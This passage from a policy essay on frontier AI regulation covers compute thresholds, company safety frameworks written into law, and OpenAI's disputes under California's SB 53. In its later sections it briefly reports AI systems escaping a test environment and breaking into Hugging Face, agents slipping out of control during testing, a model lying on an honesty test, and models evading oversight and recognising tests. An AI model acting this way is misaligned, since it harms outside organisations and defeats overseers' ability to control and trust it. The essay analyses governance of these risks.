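| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ (3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning) | Training cost over $100 million (over $10 million for fine-tuning) | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
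| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Anthropic's federal proposal (June 2026) | 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposal |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later, he signed SB 53, which used the same training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

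The extra tests suggest that lawmakers doubted that the operation count alone would spare small companies. An investor-backed startup can raise $70 million, and chips get cheaper every year. Committee analyses by the California State Assembly show that SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during the summer of 2025. Companies above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties.

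Under a revenue test alone, a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties. Anthropic's proposal (2026) closes this gap by counting research spending as an alternative to revenue.

### One outline, different dangers

The compute threshold most resembles a coincident boundary, like the museum's outline of California, because different groups use it to address different dangers. CSIS finds that all the American bills it compared cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that AI commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Biden administration's export officials were concerned about a foreign rival. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), their AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration later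 abandoned, also used 10²⁶.

These officials could disagree about which danger was the real one, as long as they agreed that the largest models were the ones to watch and agreed on how to recognise them.

The EU and the American states measure training compute in the same unit and count it the same way, but their thresholds differ tenfold. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so the gap equals only about 20 months of growth.

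People who want an international treaty to stop dangerous AI disagree far more about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which would have outlawed Llama 3.1 405B, and two others would allow up to 10²⁷. A threshold that only triggers paperwork is easier to agree on than one that bans training.

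### Is a crude measure good enough?

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reason that more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier, but that none of these links is perfect.

They defend the threshold only as a first filter. Models above it should be examined more closely, and the results should determine which safeguards they need. Regulators already use such filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full risk assessment, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting the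 computation without improving its methods produces a weaker model.

Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, called the policies "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Better data and training methods were also letting small models beat large ones. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with over 20 times as many parameters.

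Training computation depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and a small model may learn from much more text than a large one. Llama 3 8B, the smaller model, learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon from 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula, Llama used about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. Llama, the better model, therefore used about a fifth as much computation. But both were well below either legal threshold, so the example is only weak evidence about models at the frontier.

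Hooker recommended a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. Moving the threshold would keep it from going out of date. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what everyone else released.

Heim and Koessler complained that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, but both sides consider training compute a poor measure of risk. They mainly disagree about whether it is still good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look.

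### Reasoning models, distillation and DeepSeek

Soon after both papers appeared, companies began to sell reasoning models, which do much more computation while they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold counts this computation. It suggests that an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Such a model would be below both the American and the European thresholds.

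California and the EU count later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, toward their thresholds. Heim and Koessler had advised against this, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computation as the original run. Counting it may not help much with reasoning models either. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training that prepares a model for long reasoning can take very little computation and still improve the model greatly.

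Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, creates another gap. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a small model that stays under 10²⁵ operations and is nearly as capable as the large one it learned from. Fenwick, a law firm, adds that such a model may still fall under the EU's rules, because officials can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. New York's legislature tried to close the gap in the RAISE Act, which, as passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

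The best-known test of the thresholds came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's training, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

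This supports Hooker's prediction that very capable models would fall below the threshold, but it does not show that the most capable models do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation, and by late 2026 the best models had been trained with roughly 10²⁷ operations. A compute threshold is therefore likely to catch the first model with a dangerous new ability and miss later models that acquire it with less compute. That may satisfy someone who fears that the first superintelligent system will escape control, but it is much less useful to someone who fears that terrorists will download a model, because one of those later models would serve them just as well. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in SB 53, finding that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose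 catastrophic risks, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators would then have to supervise many models that were no longer remarkable.

The count can also be harder to check than it looks from the formula. Cloud companies could verify a developer's figures, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that developers do not necessarily disclose exactly how much computation they used, or even track it.

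### Which way to move the line

Each camp has criticized the thresholds. In October 2026, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump whose views on regulation are close to the accelerationists', attacked the 10²⁵-FLOP threshold in a bill that he said Anthropic had written, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Sacks is right that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models. But the bill would exempt nearly every startup if it kept the revenue and spending tests that Anthropic proposed in June.

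Others who dislike heavy regulation prefer a high threshold to none. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the free-market Reason Foundation approved of SB 53's scope, provided that the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called thresholds a poor tool for policymakers in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He later joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. His involvement shows that a critic of thresholds could help apply a law that depends on them, though it doesn't mean he changed his mind.

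People who hold the normal-technology view have a more basic reason to doubt compute thresholds. They think a model's danger depends largely on how people and institutions use it, which can't be inferred from the number of training operations.

The compute line leaves out most of the systems that worry the present-harms camp. A program that screens job applicants or flags families for benefit fraud may use a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations. Hooker similarly pointed out that language models give toxic answers and leak private data at sizes far below either threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warned that governments might divert staff and money from such problems. Cohere had a commercial interest in the argument, since it competed with companies that trained much larger models. Heim and Koessler agree that a compute line is the wrong tool for discrimination in hiring or public services,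 and say that most AI rules should not depend on one. This is a fair answer about the law's design, but it doesn't address the worry about limited staff and money.

In Europe, the strongest pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent member of the catastrophic-risk camp, also supported a revision. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the technology, and the Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026. But it had not committed to a change by April, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in October.

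### Why 10²⁶ outlived Biden's order

Trump's revocation ended a duty to report to the federal government, but state legislators who wanted to regulate the largest developers still needed a way to define them. They could use the compute threshold in Biden's order, which companies already understood, and attach their own duties to it without defending the rest of the order.

Legislators could also change which companies were covered without changing the compute threshold. When startups complained, California raised the revenue threshold. In practice, the law now separates the largest companies from the rest in large part by revenue, and the compute threshold mainly establishes that a company trains big models.

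The obvious replacement for a compute threshold is a capability threshold, and Anthropic's proposal says that one may eventually be necessary. But Anthropic had already found with its own policy that nobody could say for certain when a model had crossed such a threshold. A company can dispute the meaning of a biology test for months, but it has much less room to dispute a training-compute figure, which is calculated by multiplication.

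The threshold also tends to stay where it is because people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper chips let more small companies reach it, which is a reason to raise it. Anthropic wants the American threshold to be ten times lower, while Sacks objects to that figure.

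The criteria for California's own review favour a measure like training compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the department must consider in its annual recommendation on whether to update SB 53's definitions. The department should aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claimed these three advantages, among others, for training compute. A test of a finished model's abilities lacks at least one of them, because developers can't apply it before training. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

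The training-compute threshold may matter less if California changes the rules for companies below it. In November 2026, a separate state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators follow that recommendation literally, companies will have to meet those standards however little compute they use.

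## Company safety policies written into law

A compute threshold determines which companies a law covers, but legislators must also decide what those companies have to do. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels largely borrowed the safety framework, a document that the companies had invented. Each company still writes its own framework, but in California it now breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. Watchdogs, lawyers and officials therefore have a reason to argue about individual phrases, and in February 2026 a dispute over one phrase became the first public test of the California law.

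### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when few companies had published a framework. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol before training, follow it, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued, so a court might eventually have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's protocol allowed it.

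Much of the catastrophic-risk camp supported the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. So did Elon Musk, who owned an AI company that the bill might have covered. The present-harms camp had no common position. SAG-AFTRA, an actors' union better known for opposing digital copies of performers, urged the governor to sign, as did the National Organization for Women.

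Accelerationists led much of the opposition. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would drive developers out of California and discourage them from releasing models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize how people use a model, which is also a reason not to hold its developer responsible for everything others do with it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

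Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that the small, specialised models the bill left out could be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. These arguments resemble those of the present-harms camp and the normal-technology view, but they probably don't fully explain the veto, because Newsom later signed a bill open to the same objections.

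### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025, the group recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, based on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two bills' duties for the largest developers.

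| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it before training, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it, publish it with any necessary redactions |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No rule |
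| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Customers renting large computing clusters | The cluster's operator must check who they are | No rule |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

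SB 53 works much like one of Grinnell's forms. The legislature set the headings, and each company fills in the answers. The company must explain how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what it will do about them, how it protects its model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law does not set a minimum standard for the answers. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

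This made the law much easier for companies to accept, because most of the largest already had frameworks and SB 53 did not expose them to a court's judgment of what risk was reasonable. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal rules as complying with California's. After the signing, it welcomed the law as a step towards a common national standard. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states making their own rules for AI.

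Supporters of SB 1047 accepted the weaker SB 53 because it would at least make voluntary promises enforceable. Encode, an advocacy group, co-sponsored both bills. Others thought it was better to leave the standards open. Dean Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for a newsletter by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. Gallagher agrees that officials should not write the technical rules but argues that companies should not write the rules for themselves either.

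New York and Illinois built on California's law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53, although New York also created an office to oversee developers. Illinois restored another part of SB 1047 by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its law, adopted in July 2026, is the first in any state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company followed its framework, but a company whose framework promises little can pass easily.

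### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including company representatives, academics and campaigners. Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting. They published three drafts and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

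The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers whose models pose systemic risks. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework, set risk levels, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and report to the AI Office on each model. These commitments closely follow the companies' own policies, except that a regulator can read the full documents.

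The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, which are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Civil rights campaigners had wanted discrimination on that list. The third draft instead listed it among the risks companies could choose to consider, and Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the drafting in protest. Under the final code, companies are to consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. The present-harms camp therefore got a much looser duty than the specific ones the catastrophic-risk camp secured.

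Companies split over the finished text. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and more than a dozen smaller companies signed the whole code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta did not sign, saying the code created "legal uncertainties" and went beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were also missing from the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

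The separate chapters let xAI accept the safety rules without the copyright rules. The Act also applies to companies that do not sign, so Meta's refusal was less of a break than it seems. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, while Meta must persuade the AI Office by other means.

### One phrase in OpenAI's framework

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High ability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this classification as a precaution. The model had passed all three indicator tests. In one of them, it succeeded in 80% of simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI thought these results were not enough to prove that the model had reached High, but it could no longer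 rule that out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists each dangerous capability, the harm it might cause, and the safeguards it requires. For High capability in cybersecurity, these include safeguards "against misalignment", meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. The framework requires them "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use by OpenAI's own staff.

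The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI was using the model without these safeguards, in breach of its framework and SB 53. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It cited the neighbouring column of the framework's table, which describes the possible harm. According to that column, a model that can escape OpenAI's controls threatens the company's ability to manage every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

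OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework was "ambiguous". It promised to make its intended meaning clearer in later versions. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The list of safeguards already contains one condition, large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as a second if it had meant to. Another table in the framework already covers long-range autonomy and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with this ability also reaches High in any category. The cybersecurity rule would add very little if it, too, applied only to autonomous models.

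But OpenAI's reading has some support. People often interpret a rule by its purpose, and the danger that the safeguards are meant to prevent depends partly on autonomy. At least one outside reader had doubts before the dispute. The summary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity but added "probably".

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment. Some evidence in the same system card suggested the model did have such autonomy. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI, the American testing institute, saw the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't prove the model could have carried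 out a whole attack alone, but OpenAI had replaced a condition it had met, the High rating, with one that nobody could measure well.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months and believed that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring examined the model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use, so its defence depended on the phrase.

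No court or regulator has publicly decided who was right. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and in February the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. The question became more urgent in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The breach suggests that the risk was real, but not that the earlier model had the same ability.

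### Who pays for vague wording?

The dispute supports the idea that vague wording can help people cooperate but cause trouble once the text is binding. While the framework was voluntary, a safety researcher could read it as a strict rule and an engineer as a flexible one, and neither had to find out which OpenAI meant. After SB 53 took effect, the difference between those readings might have cost the company up to $1 million per violation.

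So far, though, the vagueness has hurt OpenAI less than the people trying to hold it to its promises. Courts often interpret unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, but they are usually more reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 also makes allowance for a company's statements about compliance if they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that writes its own rules may therefore benefit from leaving them unclear, although it risks its reputation. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their plans and change them.

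More exact wording would not end such disputes. Gallagher writes that in August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a programming model that had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The 50% limit needed no interpretation, so the argument was about which models the rule covered.

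In its framework, Google promises new safety tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a test of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing tests still applied, then added that it had done more. Gallagher suspects that the mode was running on a new model, which Google announced a week later. The evidence is circumstantial, but the example shows that people can also dispute a fairly clear rule by disagreeing about whether a product is new.

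### Two frameworks in one company

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. It is also OpenAI's public summary under the EU code. The *Preparedness Framework* remains in force as company policy, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach. The two documents share some wording, but that wording has different consequences in each.

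| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI's framework under California law |
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main categories | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
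| Highest level for cybersecurity | Critical: a model that can, for example, attack well-protected targets in new ways, given only a general goal | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| What OpenAI does at that level | Halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards and security | Does not release the model unless safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |

The legal document covers more kinds of risk and smaller disasters, but it leaves out the promise to halt development at a specified level of cyber ability. OpenAI explains the difference by saying that its own policy sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. It is reasonable for a company to want to keep some rules voluntary, since it may stop experimenting with strict rules if they all become enforceable. But people who had hoped SB 53 would make the existing promises binding got a different set of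 promises.

Anthropic had separated its documents earlier. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner", with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The Midas Project is a party to these disputes, so its judgment may be harsh. Still, two of the companies that did most to develop safety frameworks now have one version for the law and another for themselves. This splits what had been a shared document, because a promise in the voluntary version may no longer count as a commitment under SB 53.

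OpenAI's second framework soon led to another dispute. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 three more times by not publishing risk tiers for GPT-5.6, for an earlier preview of that model, or for GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards gave ratings under the *Preparedness Framework*, which has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The second framework commits it to estimating risks with the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. This wording again gives the company room to argue that it complied.

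### California goes to court

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach of Hugging Face. In August, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law. The company wanted a narrow definition of an incident, covering models that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not every attempt by a model to deceive its developer.

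In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older, general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit mainly concerns the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

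A court may therefore examine OpenAI's promises without settling what SB 53 requires. If the state wins on this point, moving a promise from a legal framework to a voluntary one may protect a company less than it expects, because a false statement to customers can be unlawful wherever it appears.

Four advocacy groups also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceX under the unfair competition law that month. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own public warnings about catastrophe, so groups with different priorities could share the case.

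### Negotiating the meaning in advance

Gallagher points out that no independent body could have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. The AI Act provides for something close to this in "regulatory sandboxes", where a company develops and tests an AI system under a public authority's supervision. The authority explains what the law requires, and the two sides write a report at the end. Every EU country has to set up at least one sandbox.

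*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) applies Star and Griesemer's concept to this process and identifies two boundary objects, the AI system and the legal requirements. An engineer sees the system as something to build, while a lawyer sees it as something to assess. A requirement such as "human oversight" may be a specification to the engineer and an obligation to the lawyer. The paper also applies Lee's idea of boundary negotiating artifacts to the documents, software and test results that people use to work out what the requirements mean.

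One of their examples is a small company with a program that evaluates job applicants. The Act requires the program to be robust and subject to human oversight, but the detailed European standards are unfinished. In a sandbox, the company proposes a design and a way to test it, the authority responds, and the two repeat this until they agree on what is sufficient. Other companies and authorities can then learn from the final report. The Commission can also use lessons from many sandboxes to revise the rules.

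Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that some legal uncertainty is necessary because it leaves people room to work out how an abstract rule applies to a new technology. They warn against "premature closure", which would fix the details before anyone had learned enough. This is a good argument against writing every test into a statute, but it does not excuse OpenAI's handling of its framework. Uncertainty is useful only if the people affected can question an interpretation before someone relies on it, and OpenAI announced its interpretation unilaterally when it released the model.

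A related team, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), has designed software for these negotiations. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* describes three groups that need one another's knowledge. Developers know their system but struggle to turn legal language into engineering tasks. Testing experts have to gather suitable tests from many places and combine the results by hand. Authorities know the law, but some have almost no technical expertise. The software gives all three a catalogue of tests, helps them match each legal requirement to a measurement, and displays the results on a shared dashboard.

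The results still need interpretation. Landa-Oregi and colleagues point out that 99% accuracy in recognising objects may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians. They have not yet properly evaluated the tool, so there is little evidence that it helps people agree.

Sandboxes also mainly suit smaller companies that want help from a regulator. A frontier lab may have more technical staff than the authority supervising it and may not want to reveal its methods. The AI Office is responsible for a sandbox for general-purpose systems, which would be the more relevant test. A company in OpenAI's position could use such a sandbox to ask before a release whether a safeguard was required.

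### The proposals in Congress

The White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. In June, OpenAI suggested that Congress instead turn recent state measures, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill, into national law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this approach "reverse federalism".

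By December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, but none had become law. All three would go further than the state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is closest to California's approach in one respect, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Even SB 1047 did not go that far, since it left the release decision to the developer and let the state challenge that decision in court.

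The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

These proposals reuse the evaluations and the conditional halt from the companies' frameworks but take the final decision away from the company. Officials would still have to interpret words such as "dangerous", and companies would still dispute those interpretations. But under Schiff's bill, a company that found a rule ambiguous could not release the model until the regulator accepted the company's reading.

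## The International AI Safety Report

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models needs some account of what models can do and what might go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to give governments a shared account. It reviews existing research on general-purpose AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate research. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to support the second, while the other 29 countries involved all stayed.

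### Who writes it

The governments at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 agreed to support the report. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government (2025) promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) call for an open process and a synthesis of published research.

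According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These model developers could object to a sentence but not remove it, because the writers decided which comments to accept.

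Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The panel gives "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy, and the report contains no specific policy recommendations. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page.

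The UK government said that the report's guiding principles drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But the IPCC gives governments much more power over its reports. Scientists draft them, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. One government can hold up a sentence for days, but once it has approved the summary, it will find the summary hard to disown. No government can strike a line from the AI report, and none has formally accepted an edition of it. This makes it easy for governments to take part, but taking part commits them to very little.

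The contributors come from at least three of the four camps. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", were senior advisers on the first and second editions. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, helped write both. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the model card proposal, helped write the first. Neither edition lists a well-known accelerationist.

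Charlotte Stix, who helped write the second edition, had earlier proposed with Matthijs Maas that the opposing sides agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. The report's contributors do the reverse, agreeing on a description of the evidence and leaving the policy to others.

### Putting a dispute into words

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". It usually describes a dispute by setting out what "some experts" and others think, with references for each side. It also lists the missing evidence that might settle the dispute. An asterisk marks any reference from an AI company, and any preprint with at least half its authors at one, so readers can allow for a commercial interest.

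The report sometimes identifies the assumptions that divide the two sides, so readers can at least see what would have to be true for each side to be right. The second edition reports that some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, while others expect large falls in jobs and wages. These economists disagree partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

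Loss of control is harder to describe fairly, because the contributors disagree about whether it is a serious possibility. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called it hypothetical and attributed the concern to "a subset of researchers". The table compares the two full editions' sections on loss of control.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
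|---|---|---|
| What it means | "Hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| How likely it is | Three views: implausible, likely, or modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe | Two views: implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe |
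| Worst outcome | Some experts take human marginalisation or extinction seriously | The same |
| Existing models | Not capable of undermining human control, and experts agree on this | "Early signs" of the relevant abilities, but too weak for loss of control |
| Recent change | Modest growth in the relevant abilities | Better planning and evasion of oversight; models regularly recognise tests |
| What it depends on | What AI can do, and whether it would use those abilities against people | The same, and where people deploy it |

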